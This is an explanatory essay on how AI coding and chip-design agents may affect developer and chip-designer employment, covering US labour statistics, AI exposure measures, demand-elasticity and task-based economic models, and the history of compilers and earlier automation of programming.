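# Economic effects of automating software development and chip design

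## What do software developers and chip designers do, and how much of it is automated?

Software developers create the programs that run on computers, phones and other machines. Chip designers create the integrated circuits, or chips, that carry out the instructions in those programs. Both jobs have long been partly automated. Since the 1950s, compilers have translated code that people can read into instructions for a processor, and chip designers stopped drawing most circuits by hand decades ago. The latest automation uses large language models, AI systems that learn to produce text and code from huge amounts of both. These systems became widely known in November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Four years later, AI can do work at most stages of software development and several stages of chip design. Economists and employers disagree about how this will affect the number of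 jobs, pay and the prospects of beginners. Much of the disagreement is about what people in these jobs do all day and how much of it AI can take over.

### The stages of software work

If a bank wants its customers to be able to freeze a lost card from their phones, somebody first has to find out exactly what the feature should do, such as whether a payment already under way should go through and who may unfreeze the card. Developers then design the change, deciding which part of the bank's systems will store the card's status and how the other parts will get it. They write the code and test it, partly with small programs that run the new code and compare the results with the right answers. A colleague reviews the change before it joins the shared code, and the team releases it, often to a few customers first. Maintenance can then go on for decades, because faults turn up and the law, the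 phones and the bank's other systems keep changing.

Estimates of how much time developers spend writing code vary with who is studied and what counts as coding. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), a field study, 21 developers spent on average 29% of their week writing code, 17% in meetings, 14% debugging (finding and repairing faults) and 10% running tests. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a study of 484 Microsoft developers in which coding took only 11% of the working week, against the 20% that the developers thought ideal. It also cites a survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, that put the share above 60% but counted debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) as coding. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because writing, debugging and testing together come to 53% in the 21-person study,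 which is not far from JetBrains' figure. The exact shares are unreliable, since one sample is tiny and another comes from a single company. Still, writing new code probably takes less than a third of a typical developer's time, and work on code in a broad sense about half.

### The stages of chip work

Chip design begins with a specification of what the chip must do, how fast it must run, and how much power and area it can use. Engineers then describe the circuit in a hardware description language such as Verilog. This description, called register-transfer level (RTL) code, looks like a program, but it describes blocks of circuitry that all operate at once and the data that moves between them at each tick of the chip's clock, rather than a list of steps. In logic synthesis, software translates the RTL into a network of logic gates, the small circuits that compute operations such as AND and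 OR. In layout, other programs place the gates on the silicon and route the wires between them, and engineers adjust the result until every signal arrives on time. The finished layout then goes to a factory.

Engineers verify the chip throughout the design process. They simulate the RTL with large numbers of test inputs, prove mathematically that the gates match the RTL, and check the layout against the factory's manufacturing rules. The software for these steps is called electronic design automation (EDA). Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA together hold over 85% of the EDA market, according to chip industry analysts Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026).

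Chip companies worry about mistakes more than most software companies do because nobody can rewire a finished chip. When the bank finds a fault in its card software, a developer can correct the code and release a new version, perhaps the same day. The bank loses some working hours and suffers whatever harm the fault did in the meantime. A chip factory prints each layer of the circuit through a mask, a kind of stencil for light, so a corrected design usually needs new masks and a new production run, which takes months. Chips from the first run may be worthless, and the product they were meant for may miss its launch. If the fault is found only after sale, the maker may have to replace the chips, as Intel offered to do in 1994 with Pentium processors that got certain divisions wrong. Engineers can sometimes work around a fault by changing the software that runs on the chip, but not always.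 An undetected AI error therefore tends to cost far more in a chip than in an app.

### Jobs and pay in the official statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,717,800 software developers in 2025 (*Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*). Their median pay was $135,980 a year, against $50,980 for all US workers. The lowest-paid tenth earned less than $82,460 and the highest-paid tenth more than $214,670. The table also covers three related occupations, and its job counts for programmers and hardware engineers come from the bureau's employment tables.

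| Official occupation | Jobs, 2025 | Median annual pay, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,717,800 | $135,980 |
| Software quality assurance analysts and testers | 187,600 | $104,300 |
| Computer programmers | 110,800 | $100,390 |
| Computer hardware engineers | 76,100 | $161,740 |

The separate official category for "computer programmers" can mislead. Officially, developers work out what users need and design the program, and programmers write the code, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that some developers write it themselves. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), by two economists at the US central bank, argues that this division understates how much developers code. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists tasks for developers such as designing software and meeting clients, which suggests that they code only a little. Crane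 and Soto compared this with the duties developers report and concluded that most are hands-on coders. There are about fifteen developers for every official programmer, so a fall in the number of "computer programmers" may reflect job titles more than demand for people who code.

Most software developers work outside the famous technology companies. Only 10% work for software publishers. Another 29% work in computer systems design, an industry made up largely of contractors who build systems for other organisations, and 11% work in finance and insurance.

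The Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't count chip designers as a separate occupation. The closest category, computer hardware engineers, includes people who work on processors, circuit boards and memory devices, according to the bureau's *Computer Hardware Engineers*. In 2024 only 21% of them worked for makers of semiconductors and other electronic components. Some chip designers are presumably counted among the 199,700 electrical engineers and 98,200 electronics engineers in the United States, most of whom design other things. Figures for hardware engineers are therefore a rough proxy for chip designers, since they include many people who don't design chips and probably leave out some who do.

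### Tasks and jobs, assistants and agents

A task is one piece of work, such as writing a function, a named block of code that does one thing. A job is the set of tasks an employer pays one person to do, so automating a single task can raise that person's output only by a limited amount. If a task takes up a share *s* of the working week, and a tool does it instantly while everything else stays the same, the worker can produce at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as much as before. With *s* at 11%, the Microsoft figure for coding, that is 12% more output. At 29% it is 41% more. At 53%, the share for writing, debugging and testing together, output could slightly more than double.

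Checking the tool's work lowers these figures. Programmers who used GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions, according to research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). But the ceiling rises as AI takes on more kinds of task, so the difference between assistants and agents matters.

A coding assistant suggests code as a person writes, and the person accepts, edits or ignores each suggestion. A coding agent takes on a whole task, such as extending the bank's card-freezing button to business accounts. It reads the existing code, makes the changes, runs commands and tests, and returns the result. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 31% of developers reported using agents. In a smaller follow-up in April 2026, 59% did.

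Using an agent changes what the developer does. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 agent users in August and September 2026, recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey platform, so the sample does not represent developers in general. Most reported a lighter workload, but many found supervising agents mentally demanding. Respondents' attention had shifted towards deciding what to hand over, when to step in and which of the agent's actions to approve. Even among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without a close look. How much freedom an agent had depended more on the developer than on the kind of work, so two people with the same job title may now do rather different work.

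### How researchers measure exposure

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, or that people already use AI for. One way to estimate it is to ask raters. For *GPTs are GPTs*, a widely used study with data from 2023, Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock had human experts and OpenAI's GPT-4 judge whether a language model could cut the time for each O*NET task by at least half. The study has several scores because some tasks qualify with the model alone and others only with extra software built around it. If four of an occupation's ten tasks qualify with the model alone and four more with extra software, its exposure is 40% on the narrow count and 80% on the wide one. A middle score gives the software-dependent tasks half weight, which makes the exposure 60%.

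Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, publishes data on what people ask Claude to do, and uses Claude to match each request to the closest O*NET task. In the first release, from February 2025, more than a third of requests matched tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 3.4% of US jobs. A later version gives more weight to tasks that people hand over entirely, and programming and data jobs again held most of the top places, according to the technology-careers site Built In. Claude's users probably lean towards coding, though. Crane and Soto cite a study of ChatGPT's consumer plans in which only 4.2% of prompts were about programming, and they suspect that personal use explains part of the gap.

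Ratings and usage often identify different occupations as the most exposed. For each measure, Crane and Soto grouped the most exposed occupations, covering about a fifth of employment, and found that only about half of the workers in one group were also in the other. The measures agree almost completely on coding-intensive occupations, where 99.5% of workers are in the top group by ratings and 98.2% by usage, compared with 17% to 18% of other workers. Crane and Soto chose to study coders partly because of the usage data, so the usage result is a little circular and the ratings are the more independent confirmation.

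Crane and Soto's list of coders excludes hardware engineers. O*NET rates the importance of programming at 2.5 out of 5 for hardware engineers, below Crane and Soto's cutoff of 2.76, and at 4.75 for computer programmers. Their findings about coders may therefore not hold for people who design chips.

In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which combines five measures of AI exposure into one classification. Three measures come from ratings and two from records of how people use Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The bureau ranked occupations on each measure, took the median rank from the ratings and the median rank from the usage records, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the occupations into four categories from "low" to "very high". According to the trade publication TechInformed, 206 occupations, including web developers,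 are in the top category.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that these categories do not forecast employment, pay or the adoption of AI, and do not separate AI that does the work from AI that helps a worker do it. "Very high" only means high compared with other occupations. The ratings also assume AI from mid-2023 or earlier, before coding agents came into wide use, so they probably understate what AI can do today. All five measures treat the tasks in a job as independent, though a single task that only a person can do may delay all the rest.

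### What AI agents do at the end of 2026

Software developers now use agents at most stages of their work. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) used them to draft and check requirements documents, build whole features, debug, analyse logs and refactor code. For software that large companies depend on, they usually handed over only small, well-defined tasks that took an agent about a minute or less, but they were describing the first half of 2026, and more capable models have come out since. Chip agents are newer. In July 2026 all three big EDA suppliers presented agents that run for long stretches without help, including a Synopsys agent for verification (Burke, 2026, *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*). Synopsys (2026) also advertises teams of agents that handle design, verification and debugging together. It planned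 to make its set of seven specialised agents generally available only by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Suppliers also mean different things by "autonomous", and their agents still depend on the older design tools (Downing, 2026, *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*).

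## When does automating part of a job create more jobs, and when fewer?

Exposure scores measure how much of a job AI could affect, but not whether employment in that job will grow or shrink. Faster work lets an employer produce the same software with fewer people, but it also makes software cheaper to produce, so customers and managers may want much more of it. Economists broadly agree that the net effect depends mainly on how much demand rises as the product gets cheaper. This has been poorly measured for software and apparently not measured at all for chip design.

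### Scale, reallocation and productivity

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied hiring at 5,414 multinational firms after GitHub Copilot went on sale to companies in January 2023. They organise the problem with an accounting identity. The number of workers that a firm needs in one group, say its junior software engineers, is

*L* = *m* × *T* ÷ *a*

where *T* is the firm's total volume of software tasks, *m* is the share of those tasks that the firm gives to the group, and *a* is the number of tasks that each worker in the group completes. Raymond and Dillon call a change in *T* scale, a change in *m* task reallocation and a change in *a* productivity.

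Suppose a firm has 1,200 tasks a month. It gives half to juniors, who each complete 10 a month, and half to seniors, who each complete 20, so it needs 60 juniors and 30 seniors. A coding assistant then lets everyone complete 50% more tasks. If nothing else changes, the firm needs only 40 juniors and 20 seniors. If lower costs lead the firm to take on 1,800 tasks, it needs 60 and 30 again. But seniors with assistants may also keep small tasks that they used to give to juniors. If the juniors' share of the 1,800 tasks drops to a third, the firm needs 40 juniors and 40 seniors. That is ten fewer people than at the start, and seniors make up half the team instead of a third.

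If developers spend more time reviewing and debugging AI code than they save by not writing it, productivity *a* falls and the firm needs more people to do the same work.

Raymond and Dillon could see how many people each firm employed and hired, but not *T*, *m* or *a*, so they couldn't split the overall change into its three parts. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm partly separates them. Both groups share the same *T*, so any difference between them must come from reallocation or productivity. This let them trace a fall in hiring to juniors in coding-heavy roles. The comparison can't show whether the industry as a whole gains or loses jobs, since a firm's volume may grow only because it takes customers from rivals. A firm may also hire less because its managers expect AI to improve, before anybody has become more productive.

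The identity is true by definition, but it can't be used to predict how much *T* will grow when software becomes cheaper, because that depends on demand.

### From productivity to price to jobs

*AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) works out the simplest case, in which labour is the only cost and competition forces sellers to pass on every saving. If productivity rises by a factor of *g*, the price falls to 1/*g* of its old level. The price elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If *e* is constant, purchases rise by a factor of *g* to the power *e*. Each unit now takes only 1/*g* as much labour, so employment changes by a factor of *g* to the power (*e* − 1).

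With *g* = 1.5 and *e* = 0.5, purchases rise by 22% while each worker produces 50% more, so the industry needs about 18% fewer people. With *e* = 1.5, purchases rise by 84% and the industry needs about 22% more people. At *e* = 1 the two effects cancel and employment stays the same. In this simple case, whether the industry gains or loses jobs depends only on whether *e* is above or below 1, and if it is above 1, faster progress creates jobs faster.

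However, software firms also pay for computing, offices, marketing and much else besides labour. If labour is 60% of the cost and other costs per unit stay the same, a 50% rise in productivity lowers the price only to 0.6/1.5 + 0.4 = 0.8 of its old level. Even with *e* = 1.5, purchases then grow by only 40%, so employment falls by about 7%. Jobs grow only if *e* is above about 1.8, rather than 1.

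AI also costs money. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts the cost at $100 to $250 per developer per month for moderate use and $500 to $2,000 for heavy use of agents. Median US developer pay is about $11,300 a month, so heavy use adds roughly 4% to 18% to the cost of a developer, or somewhat less once the employer's spending on benefits is counted. The table adds these costs to the example and assumes in every row that developers become 50% more productive.

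| Case | New price (old price = 1) | Jobs if *e* = 0.5 | Jobs if *e* = 1.5 | Break-even *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is the only cost | 0.67 | −18% | +22% | 1.0 |
| Labour is 60% of cost | 0.80 | −25% | −7% | 1.8 |
| The same, with AI at $500 a month | 0.82 | −26% | −10% | 2.0 |
| The same, with AI at $2,000 a month | 0.87 | −29% | −18% | 2.9 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because a firm that spends $2,000 a month on each developer presumably expects more than a 50% gain. But even if the money tripled each developer's output, the break-even elasticity would still be about 2.4, because the other 40% of costs would not change. The paper also counts the time people spend supporting AI, such as 45 to 90 minutes to write the specification for a medium-sized feature and 4.3 minutes for a senior developer to check each suggestion. That time should count as a reduction in *g*.

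These results depend mostly on sellers passing savings on to buyers and on other costs staying the same. If competition is weak and sellers keep the savings as profit, the price doesn't change, sales don't rise, and a 50% productivity gain removes a third of the jobs. If AI also makes marketing, support and computing cheaper, the price falls further than in the table, which lowers the break-even elasticity further. For in-house software, demand depends on a project's cost relative to its expected benefit instead of a selling price. A bank that had shelved twenty improvements to its card software as too expensive may approve eight of them once they cost a third less.

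### Why demand can run out

The elasticity of demand for a product can change as it becomes cheaper. Bessen borrows the explanation from Jules Dupuit, who observed in 1844 that when stone gets cheaper, people who already use it pay less, and others start using it in place of brick or for paving roads. People buy a product for every use worth more to them than its price. When cloth is expensive, most households own one set of clothes, and a price cut leads them to buy it for many more uses. Once cloth is cheap enough for curtains, few uses remain, so a further price cut increases sales only a little.

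Bessen fitted a model of this kind to American cotton cloth, steel and cars, and estimated the elasticity at the beginning and end of each series.

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. Later, demand grew more slowly than output per worker. The number of production workers making woven cotton and synthetic cloth fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, though imports explain part of the decline, especially since the mid-1990s.

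The pattern partly follows from the model's assumptions. Bessen shows that if the values people place on different uses follow any of several common statistical distributions, demand must be elastic at high prices and inelastic at low ones. The model fits the data closely, but this is weak evidence because a smooth curve usually fits a series that climbs for a century. The stronger evidence is that employment in three different industries rose and then fell at roughly the same times as in the model. Bessen also leaves out close substitutes and new products. New products matter a great deal for software, since smartphones created uses for it that cheaper desktop programs would not have.

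People discussing AI and software usually make this argument by citing the "Jevons paradox". In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that using coal more efficiently could increase total coal consumption, because steam power became worth using for many more things. In the software version, developers' time takes the place of coal. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) suggests the additional uses might include programs for one person, one situation or a few weeks, which nobody would have paid a developer to write. It treats the paradox as a rule of thumb and leaves open whether demand will grow by more than costs fall.

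According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), cheaper work raises demand for an occupation if demand for the work is elastic and the technology cannot easily replace the worker. People who cite the paradox to reassure developers often leave out the second condition. Economists measure ease of replacement with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the mix of two inputs shifts when their relative cost changes by 1%. A high value means that buyers readily switch from one to the other. A boom in steam power would not have raised demand for coal if a cheaper fuel had driven the same engines. Similarly, a boom in software does little to raise demand for developers if AI can make the additional software without them.

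### How elastic is demand for software?

Economists don't have a good causal estimate of how automating part of software development affects the number of jobs. The closest evidence is a comparison of growth in output with growth in output per developer. In Bessen (2026), *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, real US software output grows about 9.3% a year. Output per developer grew 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Because output grew faster than productivity, the number of developers rose. Bessen interprets this as an elastic demand response that has been stable for decades, and finds it hard to see why a further 50% productivity gain from AI would be different.

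Dividing the growth rate of software output by that of productivity overstates the elasticity, because it attributes all the growth in output to cheaper software. The result is about 2.4 with the older productivity figure and about 1.6 with the recent one. Over those two decades people also bought smartphones, companies moved their business online and incomes rose, so software purchases would have grown even at constant prices. If they would have grown by 4% a year, 5.3 points of growth can be attributed to falling prices, and the older productivity figure gives an elasticity of about 1.4. If they would have grown by 6%, the same productivity figure gives about 0.85, and productivity gains by themselves would have reduced employment. Nobody knows how fast purchases would have grown at constant prices, so Bessen's data are consistent with productivity gains either adding or eliminating jobs.

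Software prices are also hard to measure, because the product changes every year. Fleming (2024) estimated an implied price for the software and services that companies' own technology departments produce, and concluded that statisticians had underestimated the fall in software prices by 4.4 percentage points. An error that large can distort an estimate of the price elasticity of demand. Suppose spending on software grows by 5% a year. If prices fall by 2% a year, purchases grow by about 7%, for an apparent elasticity of 3.5. If prices really fall by 6.4%, purchases grow by about 11.4% and the apparent elasticity is 1.8.

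Evidence from app stores is less encouraging for developers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks new applications in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. Since mid-2025, releases of new apps have accelerated sharply at Apple and Chrome and mildly at Google, with little change at SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps never reaches even a modest number of users. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, but the data can't distinguish these explanations. I would not read this as proof that demand for software is inelastic, because many apps are already free, so cheaper development can't lower their price much, and the study excludes software that companies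 buy or build for internal use.

Crane and Soto think demand is more likely to be elastic in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to adapt and develop new products. They also think nobody can know in advance whether demand will be elastic. This seems right. It means jobs could fall for some years and recover later, and the early fall would look just like a permanent one.

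There seem to be no published estimates for chip design, but the arithmetic above suggests that the answer will differ from software's. Firms pay for a chip's design once, however many copies they sell. If design labour were 10% of the cost of a mass-market chip, a 50% gain in designers' productivity would lower the chip's price by only about 3%, and the break-even elasticity would be about 12, which is implausibly high. Cheaper design would therefore have to create work for designers mainly by making more designs worthwhile, such as specialised chips for uses that now rely on general-purpose processors. That is more plausible for chips made in small numbers, because design is a large part of their cost, but this is a guess.

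### Tasks that machines take and tasks that appear

In Bessen's model, technology makes each worker faster. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo instead model production as a list of tasks, each of which firms assign to people or machines. Automation moves a task from people to machines, so each unit of output takes less labour. They call this the displacement effect. Automation also makes the product cheaper, and if firms then sell more, they need more people for the tasks that machines can't do.

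*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) argues that technology also creates tasks in which people do better than machines, and that these "reinstate" labour. Bessen's formula leaves out this effect. These new tasks always raise the demand for labour, whereas automation may raise or lower it. The paper's analysis of US industries attributes the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement of labour by automation, especially in manufacturing, to weaker reinstatement and to slower productivity growth.

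An agent that does one-third of a team's work has the same effect on labour per unit of output as a tool that makes everyone 50% faster, since both leave two-thirds of the old labour. But somebody must now write the agent's instructions, approve its actions and check its results. If this new work takes 15% of the old hours, the team needs about 82% of its old labour for the same output, and the productivity gain shrinks from 50% to about 22%. These tasks protect jobs by adding labour to each unit of output, but this makes software more expensive than it would otherwise be and limits how far demand can grow. New tasks that improve the product, such as testing software with users the team never had time to meet, are better for developers because they can also raise demand.

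The argument fails if AI learns the new tasks about as fast as they appear. AI agents already do some of the work of writing instructions for AI and reviewing its code. New tasks may also go to people in other occupations, who may start to write code with AI's help, as Crane and Soto note. An accountant who builds a reporting tool this way adds to the amount of software work without creating work for a developer.

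### Bottlenecks inside the job

Automating a single task can raise a worker's output only so far, which limits job losses as well as productivity. The economist Alex Imas gives the example, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, of a developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for code reviews and attend meetings. If the automated task takes half of the week, output per worker can at most double (*g* can't exceed 2). If labour is also the only cost, a demand elasticity of 0.5 can remove at most 29% of the jobs, and an elasticity of 1.5 can add at most 41%. Even if customers bought nothing more, half of the jobs would remain.

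Demirer, Musolff and Yang tested the idea on more than 100,000 developers who use the code-sharing site GitHub, matching each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. By the time developers had adopted autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent, their commits (batches of saved changes) had risen by 180%, but the number of projects they worked on had risen by 50% and their software releases by only 30%. The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, a low value that means one can't easily replace the other. With two equally important inputs and this elasticity, even an unlimited supply of AI-written code would raise output by only about 26% if people did no more reviewing and releasing than before. Developers weren't assigned to tools at random, so some of the gap between commits and releases may reflect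 who adopts the tools and when. But the gap is so large that the general conclusion probably holds for the tools in use up to early 2026.

This argument fails if the automated share of the work keeps growing. Automating 80% of the work can raise output to at most five times its old level, and automating 90% can raise it to at most ten times. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect the share to grow in jumps. It models work as a series of steps that AI can carry out in unbroken chains. A firm may give AI a step that people do better, because leaving a person in the middle would break the chain. In the paper's data, AI is more likely to carry out a step if it also carries out the steps next to it. Ten suitable steps scattered through a job may therefore save less time than five in a row.

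*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models how workers use the time that automation saves. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and from an earlier model by the economist Michael Kremer in which one bad component ruins the whole product. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, output is the quality of every task multiplied together, and a worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks that machines don't do.

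Suppose a worker spends 10 hours a week on each of four tasks, and output is the product of the tasks' quality. If each task has a quality of 1, output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine then does one task as well as the worker did, the worker has 13.3 hours for each remaining task. This raises the quality of each to 1.33, and output rises to 1.33 × 1.33 × 1.33, or about 2.4. Gans and Goldfarb call this mechanism "focus". In this example, the machine could do its task at only 42% of the worker's quality without reducing output.

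A second machine of the same quality raises output from 2.4 to 4, which is a larger gain than the first machine produced. If each machine cost as much as 1.45 units of output, a firm would lose money by buying one and make money by buying two. Gans and Goldfarb therefore expect firms to automate tasks in bundles, even while AI improves smoothly. They also conclude that partial automation can raise workers' income, because each remaining task becomes more valuable. When tasks depend on one another in this way, they argue, exposure scores overstate job losses.

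The weak point is the assumption that quality rises in proportion to the hours spent. A developer with a third more time for a code review will find more faults, but probably not a third more, and at some point there is nothing left to find. If additional hours added no quality, output in the example would stay at 1 and the worker would have 10 spare hours. The firm could then make more or employ fewer people, and the outcome would depend on demand again. Even when focus works as described, higher output per worker doesn't guarantee jobs, because customers have to want the additional output.

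Focus also depends on some tasks being left for the worker. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay by Imas and a co-author, considers a firm that can automate one task for $10 million. Doing so saves little of a worker's pay if 19 other tasks still need a person, but all of it if this is the last task. Jobs made up of few tasks, such as long-haul truck driving, are therefore at greater risk than their exposure scores suggest, and software development, which combines many tasks, looks safer. But AI can take over those tasks one after another until few are left. A reader commented under the essay that such workers would become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

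## What happened to programmers when earlier tools took over coding?

Tools have taken over parts of programming several times since the 1950s, and each time somebody predicted that employers would soon need few or no programmers. The United States had about 176,500 programmers in 1970 and about 2.2 million programmers and software developers in 2020. But the growth wasn't steady, and the narrower group classified in official statistics as "computer programmers" has shrunk by about half since 2000.

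### Assemblers and compilers

The first programmers wrote each instruction in the machine's own numeric code and kept track of where every number was in memory. Assemblers took over the clerical part by letting programmers use short names for operations and memory locations and turning those names into codes, but programmers still had to work out every instruction. John Backus recalled in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that in 1954 the programmers at a computing centre usually cost at least as much as the computer. Debugging also used a quarter to a half of the machine's time, so programming and debugging made up as much as three-quarters of a centre's costs.

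Backus led the IBM team that built the compiler for FORTRAN, a language for scientific work. In *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (1957), Backus, Beeber and colleagues reported that in the team's first programs, the compiler produced 4 to 20 machine instructions for each FORTRAN statement, and coding seemed to go 4 to 20 times faster than in assembly language. In their main example, a programmer took a one-day course, then wrote a 47-statement program in four hours. The compiler turned it into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The programmer thought that coding it by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging.

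Backus and colleagues warned that a single case is seldom a good measure, especially when the authors choose it. Later estimates are also large. *Prompts First, Finally* (2024) quotes the computer scientist Frederick Brooks, who wrote in 1986 that most observers credited high-level languages such as FORTRAN with at least a fivefold gain in productivity.

Many programmers had doubted that software could do this work well. Earlier systems of this kind had made computers run five or ten times slower, and Backus's team thought that users might reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones. Much of the compiler therefore dealt with details that programmers regarded as part of their craft, such as how best to use the computer's three index registers, which helped it step through lists of numbers. According to the blogger Vivek Haldar, the computer maker Honeywell still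 conceded in a 1965 briefing that a highly skilled assembly programmer could beat a compiler, but it questioned how many such programmers there were.

The compiler's supporters mostly predicted that more people would be able to program. Backus's team wanted engineers and scientists to write their own programs, and reported successful courses of one to three days for people who had never programmed. The committee that designed COBOL, a 1959 business language that looks a little like English, had similar hopes. Some people went further and expected managers to do without programmers, according to *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), a history of such predictions by a computer science teacher. But business analysts who tried COBOL found that readable words didn't simplify the logic or data structures, as the consultancy Caimito notes in *Why We've Tried to Replace Developers Every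 Decade Since 1969* (2025).

Nobody knows exactly what compilers did to employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics began tracking programmers only in 1972, according to *How many programmers are there?* on the historian Nathan Ensmenger's website, The Computer Boys. However, the number of people in computer jobs of all kinds more than quadrupled during the 1960s, to 765,000 in 1970. *tl;dr* (2024) argues that compilers eliminated some jobs in machine-level programming and added jobs in higher-level languages. That is probably right, but there seem to be no separate counts of the two groups.

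### Programming without programmers

By the early 1970s, government forecasters expected better tools to slow the hiring of programmers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Manpower Outlook* (1974), based on interviews with computer manufacturers and visits to companies that used computers, predicted that simpler languages, ready-made programs and "software to write new software" would reduce the programming hours each application needed. It forecast that the number of programmers would grow from 176,500 in 1970 to 250,000 in 1980. *Computer Software Developers*, a private compilation of census data that uses one occupation code for every year, puts the 1980 figure at 311,180. The two counts may not match exactly, but the forecast was probably about a fifth too low. The forecasters identified the right technologies but underestimated how much new work there would be.

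The bureau was more pessimistic about keypunch operators, who typed data onto punched cards. They were the largest computer occupation in 1970, with 300,000 workers, and the one with the highest proportion of women. The bureau expected 65,000 fewer of them by 1980, because airline agents, bank tellers and other staff would type data straight into terminals. Keypunch operators, unlike programmers, did mostly one task, so they had little left to do once other staff could do it as part of their own jobs.

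In the early 1980s the predictions became bolder. The consultant James Martin published *Application Development Without Programmers*, and a British company sold The Last One, a program that wrote code from the user's menu choices. Simon Willison's *Application development without programmers* quotes Martin's argument that computers had become cheaper than people. Since the number of programmers per computer was falling fast, Martin reasoned, most computers would have to work at least partly without programmers.

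Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools came to market in the same decade. Developers were supposed to draw flowcharts and diagrams of the data, and the tool would generate the program. But a diagram has to be as exact as code before a machine can turn it into a correct program, so somebody still has to settle every detail. In 1987 the Israeli newspaper *Maariv* called programming a profession with no future. The paper's expert said that new languages and program generators cut development time in half, and that American students were already turning away from computer science.

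Martin was right that there would be fewer programmers per computer. Annual sales of personal computers grew from about 40,000 in 1976 to nearly 20 million in 1990, according to the Census Bureau report *Occupations in Information Technology* (Beckhusen, 2016). Few of those computers had a dedicated programmer, and their owners did a great deal with spreadsheets and other tools that didn't require one. But the census compilation shows that the number of programmers and developers doubled between 1980 and 1990, to 644,172, and doubled again by 2000, to 1,349,011.

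Pay held up too, although the long-run figures cover all computer occupations. Demo Memo (2016), a blog on population statistics, reports from Census Bureau data that median earnings for men working full-time in computing rose 9% after inflation between 1970 and 2014, while median earnings for all men fell 12%. Women in computing gained 23%, the same as women in general. This is a good result for an occupation that experts kept describing as obsolete, though 9% over 44 years is slow growth.

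### Packages, libraries and offshoring

A company that buys a packaged payroll program doesn't need staff to write one. In 1974 most manufacturers told the Bureau of Labor Statistics that demand for software packages was still limited because customers believed their requirements were too specialised. The bureau expected packages to reduce the number of programmers at companies that used computers and to create work for a small group of specialists at the suppliers. The suppliers did grow, but most developers still work elsewhere, and part of their job is to adapt bought software and connect it to other systems.

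Open-source libraries do the same for parts of a program. They are free collections of code for common jobs such as encrypting a message or drawing a chart, and a developer can add one in minutes instead of spending weeks writing it. They spread gradually through almost every kind of software, so there is no obvious comparison group of programmers who worked without them.

Offshoring can have a similar effect to automation on programmers in the United States. From the late 1990s, American companies increasingly sent programming work to countries with lower wages, above all India. In *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over*, Ensmenger places fears of losing programming jobs to India and Pakistan within a much longer argument over how to organise technical work. A contractor abroad, like a compiler, needs a clear description of what to build, so the easiest work to send away is work that somebody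 has already specified in detail. The official definition assigns roughly this kind of work to programmers.

### Fewer programmers, more developers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys households about their jobs and publishes yearly figures for full-time workers. The table shows its series for programmers and developers, along with their median weekly pay, not adjusted for inflation. The developer series ends in 2019.

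| Year | Programmers | Developers | Both together | Programmers' weekly pay | Developers' weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 689,000 | 707,000 | 1,396,000 | $944 | $1,081 |
| 2003 | 492,000 | 701,000 | 1,193,000 | $1,065 | $1,242 |
| 2010 | 429,000 | 973,000 | 1,402,000 | $1,218 | $1,549 |
| 2019 | 425,000 | 1,714,000 | 2,139,000 | $1,586 | $1,894 |

Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had fewer computer programmers than at any time since 1980. The household survey shows a fall to 352,000 in 2025, but about four-fifths of the decline since 2000 had happened by 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT. Relabelling, offshoring and automation could all have contributed.

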